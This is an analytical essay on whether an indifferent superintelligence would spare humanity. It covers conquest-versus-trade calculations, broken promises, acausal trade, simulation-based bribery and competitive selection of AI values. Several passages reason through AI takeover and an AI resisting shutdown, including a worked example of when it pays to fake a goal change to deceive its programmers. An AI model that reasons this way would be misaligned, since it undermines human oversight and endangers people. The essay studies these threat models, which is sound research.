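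Even a tiny share could be enough for people to live on. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, and two parts in 10,000 is more than 400,000 times that. If the Sun's output were the prize, an agent with a one in 10,000 chance of losing a war would do better to leave Earth its sunlight. Conquest would be worthwhile only if the risk of defeat and the expected damage together came to less than Earth's fraction of the light. However, the agent could wait until it was strong enough to bring them below that level. Leaving people alone is also risky, since they might build a rival AI, and an agent that feared this might see conquest as safer.

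Very capable agents could also fight when a deal would have been better for both. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains this by distinguishing how a strategy turns out from how good it looked beforehand. Suppose the weaker side in the last row of the table believes it has a 10 per cent chance of winning. It will hold out for about a tenth of the stock, 500 times the most the stronger side would give. Both regret the war that follows, but each may have acted sensibly on what it knew.

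A common argument for peaceful trade relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

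This calculation compares trade with leaving each other alone and doesn't include conquest. If Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would gain more from that than from trade. Yudkowsky's own example is horses, which people sent to the glue factory once their work was worth less than their hay. To live by trade alone, people would have to use their sunlight to make something an AI valued more than what the AI could make from the same sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

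In *Matthew Barnett's shortform*, Barnett expects that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow existing governments and institutions. He predicts that unaligned AIs will instead campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, and that people may well be better off as a result. In such a world, an AI that robbed one person would have to fight everyone who enforces the law, so its chance of winning would stay low. But people would be protected only as long as the enforcers had a reason to protect them. If AIs came to do most of the enforcing, they could respect one another's property without respecting people's.

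A deal can also fail because one side will later be able to break it. Suppose an AI that is humanity's equal today agrees to an even split and then grows until it has the 99.99 per cent chance of winning. Keeping its word is then worth 0.50, and breaking it is worth almost twice as much. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour such a bargain, because nobody could punish it. People who saw this coming would have little reason to agree to the split, and the AI would lose a deal it wanted.

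### Rewriting a goal to win trust

An agent that others don't trust to keep its promises could solve this problem by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with a story about an AI of roughly human intelligence that cares only about paperclips. Its programmers are considering whether to switch it off. It thinks of promising to look after them, but it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it includes the rest of humanity, because anyone it left out would have reason to fear it. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to do so.

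Instrumental reasons usually leave w, the weight an agent gives to what other minds want, at zero. In this story w rises to a half, and the AI now really cares about others, although it changed for the sake of paperclips.

The AI can't get the same benefit by only pretending to change its goal if other agents respond to the goal itself. Suppose the AI could make 1,000 paperclips if it survived with its old goal, but programmers who can read the goal would switch it off nine times in ten. It would then expect to make 100 paperclips. If it adopted the mixed goal, they would leave it running and it would make 500, so the change is five times better even by the standard of its old goal. But if the AI could fool the programmers 60 per cent of the time, and still had a one in ten chance of surviving when it failed, it would pretend, because pretending would bring it 640 paperclips on average.

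The argument therefore assumes that agents can see at least part of one another's goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs might show each other their code, or submit it to a shared program that reveals only their utility functions. An AI's actions would also reveal some of its goals, and an AI spread across light years would struggle to coordinate a deception. But every agent has a reason to fake the change, or to hide a program in its own code that will later restore the old goal. The other agents would look for such tricks, and so would the altered agent itself, because it would now want to protect its new goal.

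In his essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares doubts that people could understand an AI's mind well enough to make a reliable bargain with it. If people would release an AI only if it seemed likely to give them half the universe, but didn't understand its mind in detail, they couldn't tell an honest AI from one that planned to cheat. They would release either one, and the cheating AI could then use the whole universe for its own goals instead of half. Soares adds that anyone who understood a mind well enough to verify such a bargain could probably build an AI that was good to people without one. His objection is much weaker for bargains between superintelligences, which might be able to understand each other's minds.

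Some of the changes in preferences that help an agent bargain are unkind. An agent might give itself a taste for costly revenge to deter attackers, or a hatred of giving in to blackmail. If two players must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, a player that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other player has the same kind of preference. Miller and colleagues also imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies and makes itself hate green paperclips, so that enemies who want to hurt it will produce more paperclips.

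Even honesty can be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If the AI can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids the fields. With a castle worth 100 and the raided crops worth 10, the AI loses 50 on average if it can't lie and 10 if it can.

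### Which orthogonality thesis this contradicts

Miller and colleagues define a strong form of orthogonality, in which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in any environment. Their weak form requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. An AI that gives up its goal because of the agents around it is a counterexample to the strong form but not to the weak form, since a less intelligent AI in the same position might not have seen the advantage of giving up its goal. They expect an AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, because it wouldn't need to care how others treated it.

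Yudkowsky's strong form is the different claim that a goal causes no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. The bargaining argument does little to weaken it, because the paperclip maximiser in the story has no trouble thinking about paperclips. It changes its goal because it correctly worked out how to get more of them.

The title of the January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, didn't mention the strong form of the thesis. The preprint predicted that an AI among fierce competitors would abandon almost all of its original goal. The published article says this would happen "under certain plausible conditions".

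Suppose many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, any that falls slightly behind dies, and they don't agree to limit the competition. If better bargainers get more resources, an AI that devotes 90 per cent of its utility function to bargaining loses to one that devotes 95 per cent. The survivors eventually keep almost nothing of what they first wanted. If one utility function is best for bargaining, they all end up with nearly the same one.

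Miller and colleagues call this convergence "merely a possibility" and give several reasons it might not happen. The best goal near a black hole may differ from the best one in the space between galaxies. A population may also need a mixture of goals. For example, if aggressive agents do well against passive ones but waste resources fighting each other, neither type can take over completely. And the more goals AIs share, the more easily they can cooperate, which would weaken the competition driving the convergence.

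AIs could also become more alike by merging their goals. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that want to trust each other might both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each product. Neither goal disappears, because each agent takes on the weight that the other gives up. But a series of such deals can turn an agent against its original goal. Suppose the pair then meets a powerful AI that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks may be worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the agent that once wanted only paperclips now wants none to exist.

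To prevent this, an agent could add a rule never to accept a change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. Partners would then have to wonder whether the rule made the agent's new values easier to undo.

By the end of the story of the paperclip AI, thousands of AIs have adopted a little of one another's concerns, so almost all of them give some weight to human welfare. They do this because people could once have switched off an AI that later became important. A weak mind that never had such power would gain nothing from this process unless a stronger agent already cared about it.

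### Cooperation without contact

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that agents can cooperate even if they can never communicate or affect each other. Such an exchange, called acausal trade, depends on each agent reasoning about what the other will do.

Caspar Oesterheld (2017) develops one version of this idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He starts from what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that you should cooperate in a dilemma with someone who thinks as you do, because your choice is evidence of theirs. If the universe is very large, or one of many, there are probably distant agents that reason alike but want different things.

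For example, suppose agent A wants paperclips and agent B, in another universe, wants staples. With its last unit of material, A could make one paperclip or five staples, while B could make one staple or five paperclips. If each serves itself, each gets one of what it wants. If each serves the other, each gets five. Let a be the probability that B makes paperclips given that A makes staples, and b the probability that B makes paperclips given that A makes paperclips. A expects 5a paperclips if it cooperates and 1 + 5b if it doesn't, so it cooperates when

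a − b > 1/5.

B doesn't have to be an exact copy of A, as long as A's choice shifts the probability of B's choice by more than 20 percentage points.

Oesterheld argues that, to get the full benefit, all participants should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. A superintelligence that accepted this would act on other agents' values even if it wanted only paperclips for their own sake. Agents with very different final goals would then behave similarly.

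The superintelligence would have to meet demanding conditions, though. It must care about paperclips in places it will never reach, have some idea of what the distant agents want, and treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes, so A should make the paperclip, because nothing A does can affect B.

Weak minds don't count in this scheme merely because they exist. Soares illustrates this with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. An agent that plays a single round against the rock should take advantage of it, since the rock will do the same thing whatever the agent decides. Trade likewise gives the agent no reason to spare a chicken, or a person whose behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Such minds can still benefit indirectly. If some of the distant participants are powerful and care about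 chickens, the weighted sum includes the welfare of chickens.

Andrew Critch's *acausal normalcy* is about shared rules rather than single trades. Critch describes a society of civilisations that have no contact with one another, each with something like a vote on what the whole society values. They could agree on norms against harming others as easily as on trades, and a civilisation could promote a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade. Each looks for a rule that the others are also likely to find, so what is common among them helps determine what they treat as right.

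An arbitrary agent would have a reason to follow these norms if it wanted to trade with the society or feared being shut out. The norms would determine whether it also had to respect weak minds. Critch suggests that they probably include respect for boundaries, and a rule against breaking into another being's body or territory could protect a mind that can't defend itself. One reader objects that people respect boundaries largely because those who cross them meet resistance, which a superintelligence needn't fear from humans. Another thinks that human moral ideas may be a poor guide to norms shaped by conditions unknown to us.

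In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom considers whether the universe already has powerful inhabitants whose preferences and agreements set norms on the largest scale. This "cosmic host" might consist of advanced civilisations, beings who run our world as a simulation, or even gods. He argues that people may have both moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that respects such norms. A paperclip maximiser would care only about the prudential reason, which is that the host might help or hinder it. The host might want strong newcomers to be considerate to weak ones, including humans, or it might not care, and Bostrom recommends humility about what it wants.

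In all three proposals, an indifferent agent gives weight to minds that can affect how much it gets or that it expects to reason as it does. People on Earth might meet neither condition, but the agent might still spare them if some powerful agent elsewhere wanted it to.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

A more detailed argument for sparing humans relies on the possibility that the AI's world is a test. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 mailing list message by Rolf Nelson. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) sets out a version meant to withstand the usual objections.

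In some worlds, people may align a superintelligence and settle much of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that they then spend a small part of their resources simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. If a simulated AI takes over, prevents the creation of dangerous rivals and then alters itself so that it will never harm the humans on Earth, its simulators reward it with ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before altering itself, it gets at most a server to run on.

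An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell which situation it is in. Let q be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet in the real case and gains ten in the simulated one, so a paperclip maximiser spares Earth when

10q > 1 − q,

which means when q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A larger reward lowers the threshold. The AI has to alter itself early because, as it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real. By then it can no longer want to harm people. Matolcsi describes the plan as a form of acausal trade, in which people in the lucky worlds give up planets so that an AI will spare people in the unlucky ones.

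*Alignment by default* compares the probability that the AI is being tested with what it would lose by sparing Earth's sunlight, and suggests that the AI would surely put that probability above 4.54 parts in 10 billion. That would be enough reason to spare the sunlight if failing the test meant losing everything. The reply given in the paper is that such a small probability has to be weighed against others, such as the chance that the people the AI spares will fight back successfully.

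Soares rejects several versions of the simulation argument in an essay that predates Matolcsi's. He thinks an AI could tell reality from anything people could simulate today, because reality contains far more computing power. He also rejects the plan of demanding half the universe and using that half to reward simulated copies of the AI, because if the reward is 1 per cent of the universe, the AI gets 51 per cent by cooperating and 100 per cent by taking everything. Threatening to punish the copies wouldn't work either, since an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. He sees no particular reason to think simulators would reward kindness to humans, when they could as easily reward an AI for filling the universe with corkscrews.

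Matolcsi accepts the first three points but says they don't affect his plan. The simulators would be a far more advanced civilisation, the payment would come from worlds where alignment had succeeded, and it would exceed the single planet the AI gives up. He rejects threats himself, mainly on moral grounds. As for the corkscrews, he thinks that descendants of humanity would be among the beings most likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and that many of them would want people spared.

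In comments on his own essay, Soares raises a stronger objection. Being 20 per cent confident of solving alignment doesn't imply that 20 per cent of the possible worlds branching off from the present will solve it, because the outcome may already be almost settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds, and the survivors couldn't obtain a single star for the failed branches even if they offered everything they had. Matolcsi finds odds that low implausible. He also argues that the relevant worlds include any civilisation similar to ours, such as one that diverged 200 years ago, and that survivors could make up for their rarity by running more simulations.

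Soares also points out that survivors wouldn't know what the AIs in other worlds wanted. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This is a problem for trade between distant parties, but in Matolcsi's version the simulators can watch each AI and learn what it wants before they trade. Soares allows that people might survive another way, if the AI kills everyone but stores scans of their brains, and kindly aliens later buy the scans.

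Sparing Earth might require an AI to give up much more than a planet, because turning Earth into an uninhabitable factory could be the quickest way to start expanding into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and Matolcsi thinks enough people would give up resources to compensate the AI for the loss. Other problems are harder to solve by offering the AI more. It may think of so many possible simulators, with so many different wishes, that it ignores them all. It may want something so terrible that no decent civilisation would give it ten planets. It may also not take the idea seriously, as many shrewd people do not.

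Even if the argument works, it gives an AI little reason to be gentle while it is still fighting for control. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward with each person it killed, but the reward is only a few planets, which matter little to an AI that could lose the whole universe to a faster rival. He expects that such an AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might well bomb the United States if that helped it win.

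## Whether competition turns means into ends

Power and intelligence are useful to almost any agent. Some writers claim that competition will eventually leave only agents that want these things for their own sake. An agent that spends effort on anything else, such as paperclips or friendship, would fall behind one that puts everything into becoming more capable. If so, the survivors of a long contest would all want roughly the same thing, almost whatever the first agents wanted, provided that some agents in each generation differed from their predecessors.

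### From shared means to a shared end

The idea began as a moral proposal. Around 2008, people in online discussions used the phrase "universal instrumental values" for means that a very large set of agents would have reason to seek, and one contributor proposed treating those means as ends. Under a related proposal, "goal system zero", an agent would aim to improve its model of reality and to make itself more secure, partly by sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light.

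Critics replied that a means doesn't become worth wanting for its own sake just because it is useful to everyone. Destroying all rivals would also be useful to many agents, but few people conclude that it is right. They also pointed out that agents who all seek power don't share a single goal. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure as possible and another wants as much suffering as possible. Both have a reason to gain power, but each would prefer the other to have none. This would be true even if every agent wanted power for its own sake, since each would want it for itself.

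Nick Land turned the idea into a prediction on his blog *Xenosystems*. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his essay "Against Orthogonality", which describes orthogonality as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. The paper also quotes his reply that even supporters of orthogonality admit that some values, Omohundro's drives, belong to intelligence itself. Land thinks these are the only final values that matter. In his view, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a means, and an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will defeat any AI held back by other goals. He doesn't expect this to be good for people, and he regards the objection that it would doom humanity as an expression of fear.

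Land is right that a frightening prediction can still be true, but his claim about nature gives no reason to expect intelligence to replace other ends. Hunger and sexual desire do fit the claim, because they help animals survive and reproduce, and animals want food and sex for their own sake. But evolution turned many different means into ends in this way, including a taste for sugar and an attachment to offspring.

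Later defenders of Land's view make a narrower claim. They accept that a paperclip maximiser could exist and that a superintelligence needn't be friendly, but argue that when agents improve themselves and compete in complicated environments, goals whose pursuit involves becoming more intelligent have a lasting advantage.

Many supporters of orthogonality have no objection to this argument. Their thesis, in both of Yudkowsky's forms, concerns the minds that someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. It doesn't imply that competition would produce every kind of mind equally often, which would be obviously false. If the selection argument works, it refutes the separate claim that we can't infer anything about an agent's goal from its intelligence. The argument's premise that a crude goal makes an agent less efficient would, if true, also refute the strong form of orthogonality.

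### The cost of keeping a crude goal

An agent that wants paperclips has to translate "paperclip" into new terms whenever it revises its theory of physics. Land's defenders think this slows the agent's growth. They expect that an agent seeking control over whatever the world turns out to contain would have less to translate and would therefore grow faster.

Even a small tax would matter if growth went on for long enough. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and in each generation the untaxed agent doubles its resources while the taxed agent's grow by 98 per cent. After 100 generations, the taxed agent has about 27 per cent of the total. But the supply of matter limits growth. An agent that started with a single atom would need about 266 doublings to hold every atom in the observable universe, and the taxed agent would still have about 6 per cent of the total by then. The untaxed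 agent could eliminate it only with a larger advantage or by taking its resources.

The tax may also apply to the goals that Land favours. An agent that wants more intelligence has to decide whether one enormous mind is better than a billion smaller ones, and which branches of mathematics to explore. An agent that wants power has to decide whether a redesigned successor's power counts as its own. In Land's favour, competition corrects mistaken ideas of power, because an agent that holds one will tend to lose power, whereas an agent that changes its mind about what counts as a paperclip loses nothing to its rivals. Competition therefore penalises a paperclip maximiser for spending resources to prevent its goal from drifting, but not for letting it drift.

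*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason to think that crude goals are a disadvantage. It argues that an agent whose knowledge was completely separate from its values would face the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Animals avoid such searches because their values direct their attention to what matters. The paper concludes that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function.

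That conclusion goes too far. A chess program can keep the fixed goal of winning while using learned estimates to decide which positions to examine, and a paperclip maximiser could narrow its searches in the same way.

### Patient agents

Land's defenders also argue that intelligence, unlike a claw or a shell, helps in nearly every way of life and can be used to produce more intelligence. They think an agent that filled space with identical objects would stop improving, and that better agents would then overrun it.

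This is a good reason for an agent to use intelligence, but an agent can do that without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose an agent that reinvests everything grows by 10 per cent a year. One such agent wants power, and another wants as many paperclips as possible to exist 10,000 years from now. A tonne of steel invested for a century becomes nearly 14,000 tonnes, so the second agent makes no paperclips until the end. Until then, the two agents behave identically. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't favour either.

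An agent that wants paperclips immediately does worse. If it spends a tenth of each year's growth on them, it grows by 9 per cent a year. After a century it has about 40 per cent of the resources of either patient agent, and after a thousand years about a ten-thousandth. In this example, competition selects against impatience but not against wanting paperclips.

An agent can survive because its values suit the competition, or because it plans well enough to delay acting on them. Early AIs may be short-sighted and inconsistent, as people are. If so, selection might change their values considerably before patient agents appeared, and much less afterwards. More of the original values would remain if patient agents appeared within fewer generations.

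The same reasoning applies to concern for weaker minds. An agent that used a millionth of its resources to help people would grow almost as fast as one that used none, so selection would take a very long time to remove its concern. But while an agent that values paperclips can put off making them until the competition is over, an agent that cares about living people has to keep them alive throughout. If the competitors used so much energy that the waste heat boiled the oceans, this might require huge shelters and take far more than a millionth of its resources. An agent that believed only winning mattered could also deliberately remove its concern for people before selection did.

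### Successors with other goals

The patient agent's plan works only if the agents that exist after 10,000 years still want paperclips. By then the agent may have redesigned itself thousands of times and sent copies to distant stars, and at each step it has to make sure the new version keeps the old goal. An agent that would be glad for any successor to gain influence, whatever its goals, could skip these checks.

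This is the best reply to the argument from patience. To see how it works, let v be the share of its growth that an agent gives up in order to check its successors, and f the share of successors that keep its goal. In each generation, the resources devoted to the goal grow by a factor of

G · (1 − v) · f,

where G is the growth factor without any checking. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Policy | v | f | (1 − v) · f |
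|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Some checking | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Complete checking | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Content with any successor | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among agents with a particular goal, those that do a moderate amount of checking succeed most. Their values still change slowly, which gives selection new variation to act on. The agent in the last row does better than all of them because every successor counts as a success.

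Supporters of this argument point to countries whose colonies broke away but spread much of their culture. They also note that the societies that police their members' beliefs most strictly are not the most powerful ones today. These comparisons are loose because no government can read its citizens' minds or copy them exactly, and superintelligences might be able to do both. If checking a successor perfectly took almost no resources, an agent that checked completely would have v close to 0 and f equal to 1, so it would do almost as well as one that was content with any successor.

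The disadvantage of checking would probably be greatest at the edge of explored territory. A civilisation that reaches untouched solar systems gains a lot by moving quickly, and an entirely new design for a mind may offer large gains but be hard to verify. Even so, one advocate of the view that competition will continue to shape values indefinitely claims only that the probability is at least 30 per cent.

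The argument also supports Land's view less than it may seem to. An agent that is content with any successor places few limits on what its successors want, so their goals could be extremely varied. Indifference to whether one's values survive would spread, but this differs from valuing intelligence for its own sake, although agents of both kinds would be eager to build more capable successors.

### The human precedent

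Land's defenders cite human history as evidence that goals broaden as minds become more capable. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley and a wish for status, and their descendants built the Large Hadron Collider and mapped the faint radiation left from the early universe. If human drives changed this much, it seems odd to expect an AI to understand gravity fully while its goal stays as simple as it was at the end of training.

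The example counts against the idea that goals never change, but the changes haven't all gone in the same direction. People also use contraception, build monasteries and worry about fictional characters, none of which is an obvious route to power. Natural selection still favours people who want as many children as possible, but few men try to have hundreds by donating sperm, although they could. Human values have changed much faster than selection could control them. Selection may eventually bring them back under control, but so far humans are an example of intelligent agents pursuing goals that selection doesn't favour.

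An AI that could defeat all its rivals would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training, as some defenders of Land argue. But an agent that learns where a value came from would need some further reason to give it up. Parents can learn that they love their children because such love helped their ancestors reproduce, and they don't usually love them less afterwards.

### A winner that ends the competition

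These effects take time, and the competition might be short. If one AI gained a decisive lead and became a singleton, its goal would only have to survive until then. It could then prevent new rivals from appearing and pursue that goal, such as making paperclips, for the next billion years.

Land's defenders reply that a singleton must keep improving because it has to repair itself, watch for unfamiliar dangers and control its own parts. They point out that Rome and the British Empire each dominated a large region and later stagnated and broke up. But both empires had outside rivals and officials with ambitions of their own, and neither could inspect its officials' minds. The need to stay intelligent is also compatible with any final goal, since a singleton could keep up its defences in order to go on making paperclips.

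In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explained why an AI might avoid the problems that broke up human empires. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer more land had to send a general, who might make himself pharaoh, and then appoint officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge thinks that a singleton, once formed, would be permanent, so the chance that one exists should rise over time.

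Distance would still limit a singleton's control. A signal would take minutes to cross a mind spread around the Sun and years to reach the nearest star. A singleton that settled other stars would therefore have to rely on successors that made their own decisions. These successors might begin to reproduce for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to a cancer. If the singleton couldn't prevent this, competition would start again among its parts. It could also decide the risk was too great and not settle other stars.

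### Plankton

Writers who fear competition often imagine that it would eliminate everything except the drive to compete. Millidge tests this idea against nature, where competition has long been severe. Plankton drift in an ocean that varies little from place to place, and they mostly absorb sunlight and reproduce. If competition produced uniformity, one superior kind should have displaced the rest, but there are a great many kinds.

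One reason he gives is that an organism has a limited supply of energy, so becoming better at one thing usually makes it worse at another. He also argues that each new species creates opportunities for others, for example as food. The most general reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. If one kind of plankton filled the sea, any organism that specialised in attacking it would have an enormous supply of food, and rarer kinds of plankton would gain an advantage.

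Plankton also fit Land's view poorly, since they have competed all this time without evolving brains. Intelligence uses energy, and for many organisms the benefit isn't worth it. But AIs might be less varied than plankton, because software can be copied in full, while a species can't quickly adopt a rival's whole design. One commenter on Millidge's talk imagines an AI that uses each new batch of chips to run more copies of itself, which then acquire more chips.

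Competition has also produced cooperation, because groups that work together can defeat individuals that don't. Millidge thinks that friendship and love developed for this reason, and that anger developed to punish cheats. He expects AIs to cooperate under similar conditions. They would need to meet repeatedly, remember how others had behaved and have roughly equal power.

The importance of repeated meetings comes from game theory. Suppose two agents each receive 3 points in every round in which they cooperate. An agent that betrays the other gets 5 points once, but the other never trusts it again, and both get 1 point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always δ, honesty is at least as good as betrayal when

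3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is at least 1/2. Changing one assumption removes this reason for honesty. If the stronger agent can take 5 points in every round and the weaker one can do nothing about it, the stronger agent always gains by taking them, however often they meet.

This explains why equal power matters so much. Millidge notes, however, that an AI could be more powerful than any other agent without being more powerful than all of them together, in which case the others could form a coalition against it. He also thinks that moral rules such as "don't steal" save people from working out the consequences each time. A sufficiently intelligent AI might work them out every time, and might cooperate almost always without ever valuing cooperation for its own sake.

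A commenter on the talk objects that Millidge treats caring about a friend like a useful habit. As a child, the commenter learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped once there were better ways to get around. An AI could drop a habit of friendliness just as easily. Real friendship survives such changes because the friend matters for their own sake. Competition gave humans this attitude, but that doesn't show it would do the same for AIs that can already see when cooperation benefits them. Millidge replies that cooperation may be a fairly large attractor but needn't include humans or the values people consider good.

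### Selection by users

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees with part of Land's account of nature. Organisms have to maintain themselves or die, and evolution has given them internal signals that guide them toward survival. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Avoiding bitter food is a means of survival that the animal has come to care about directly. Over time organisms acquired many such signals, which the paper argues never combined into a single utility function. So even where competition turns means into ends, it may produce many specific likes and dislikes instead of one desire for power.

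The paper also argues that natural selection favours selfishness and dominance because organisms compete for the same resources. People, by contrast, keep the language models (the AI systems behind current chatbots) that are useful to them. According to the paper, language models should therefore be submissive, even to the point of flattering users who hold dangerous beliefs, and there is no apparent reason for them to want control.

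This is a sound objection to the assumption that AIs must have inherited an animal's wish to dominate, but a weaker reason to expect them never to seek power. A system that people select for completing long tasks may acquire resources because doing so helps it finish, even if it has no wish to survive. The argument also depends on people doing the selecting. If AIs came to design their own successors and compete for electricity and computers, usefulness to people would matter less, and the paper's own account of natural selection would give reason to expect more selfish systems.

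### What would happen to other minds

If Land is right and the winners want only power or intelligence, then like any agent with w at zero, they would use people or absorb their resources as it suited them. Some of Land's defenders think this future would still be far better than one full of paperclips, because it would contain ever richer minds. But those minds could flourish even if everyone else were dead, and the selection argument doesn't support the defenders' view about what is valuable.

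Patient agents with other goals would behave much the same until the competition ended. Afterwards, a few might turn out to care about weaker minds and help any that were left. If values drifted instead because nobody checked the agents' successors carefully, people would be living alongside something like an alien species. The advocate who puts the chance of continuing competition at 30 per cent or more guesses that such a future would be worth about a tenth as much as one that humans controlled. He also thinks that any plan for an AI to compete on people's behalf and later hand over what it has won would fail in that future, because the AI would have to keep its original goal through too many changes.

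A varied population of AIs might tolerate people when removing them would be more trouble than it was worth. Humans tolerate many animals for the same reason, though the animals lose their habitat when someone wants to build on it. A commenter on Millidge's talk observes that humans have mostly cooperated with others of similar power, and that human treatment of other species is not encouraging.

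People might also join the AIs. Millidge imagines minds merging into much larger ones, as single cells once combined to form animals, or joining temporarily, as slime moulds do. He thinks a merged mind would have to offer values that many others could accept, and he takes liberalism as a model because it lets people with different beliefs work together. A mind that cared only about paperclips would therefore attract few members. One commenter disagrees, arguing that a mind that wanted staples and had 1 per cent of the bargaining power could join if staples made up 1 per cent of the merged mind's goal.

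Either way, people would need something to bargain with. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could communicate as quickly as AIs do. This would remove one obstacle, but the AIs would still need a reason to include them. Another commenter expects people to die out before the question arises, because humans often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them, and selfish AIs that could copy themselves quickly would take advantage of them.

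## Whether reflection leads different minds to the same values

Reflection, in which an agent examines and revises its own values, could lead different minds to the same values even without pressure from rivals or trading partners. This would happen if careful thought about what to want always led to the same answer. One reason to expect this is that some things may really be right and others wrong, in which case minds would come to agree about morality as they do about arithmetic.

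### The argument from moral truth

The argument has three premises, which Häggström together calls the Moral Realism Tall Order:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would discover which ones are true.
3. Any agent that knows what is right wants to do it, strongly enough to override its other goals.

The argument depends on all three claims. If there were no moral truths, there would be nothing to discover. If there were moral truths but recognising them required something like sympathy, a superintelligence without it might never find them. And if knowing the truths didn't motivate agents to act on them, every superintelligence could know them and ignore them.

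One defender of the argument thinks moral realism is about 85 per cent likely to be true and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent likely. If the thesis could fail only in this way, those figures imply that the premises about discovery and motivation have a joint probability of about 59 per cent, given moral realism.

An example from Häggström shows why the argument that reflection leads to shared values needs a separate premise about motivation. In the example, a superintelligent AI wants only to win at the board game Go, and someone defines a bad act as one that breaks the Ten Commandments. The AI could easily work out that killing everyone would be bad in this sense, but its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what". It would react the same way to a definition based on pleasure and suffering. Häggström accepts that the AI would be more likely to hold back if the Ten Commandments were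 objectively true. But it would still have to discover that they were true, and the discovery would have to compel it to obey them. If moral knowledge didn't compel it, the AI could know every moral truth and still care only about Go.

Some philosophers would reply that an agent with no motivation to avoid killing doesn't really believe that killing is wrong. This protects the premise about motivation but makes the premise about discovery harder to defend. The AI wouldn't need moral beliefs in this demanding sense to win at Go, or even to predict exactly which acts people would condemn and which arguments would persuade them after a million years of thought.

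A superintelligent agent might avoid learning moral facts. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests. This may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity. A paperclip maximiser that expected studying ethics to turn it away from paperclips would have a similar reason to avoid it.

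### Pain on future Tuesdays

Defenders of the argument from moral truth think that being able to imagine an expert on ethics who doesn't care about ethics is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be like that. One can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who is right about everything except evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to have that gap. A paperclip maximiser would need an excellent grasp of moral philosophy to deceive people and of mathematics to take over the world, and people learn about both subjects by reasoning. The defenders find it odd that such general ability would fail on one subject.

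Their main example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. They say a fully rational person would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and would start to care. In the same way, they say, a superintelligence would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

The details of the example make this less convincing. Parfit's man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. He isn't missing any fact that more intelligence would supply. Parfit used the case to argue that a desire can be irrational even if it is consistent and well informed. The argument can't assume that enough intelligence would remove such desires, because that is what it is supposed to prove.

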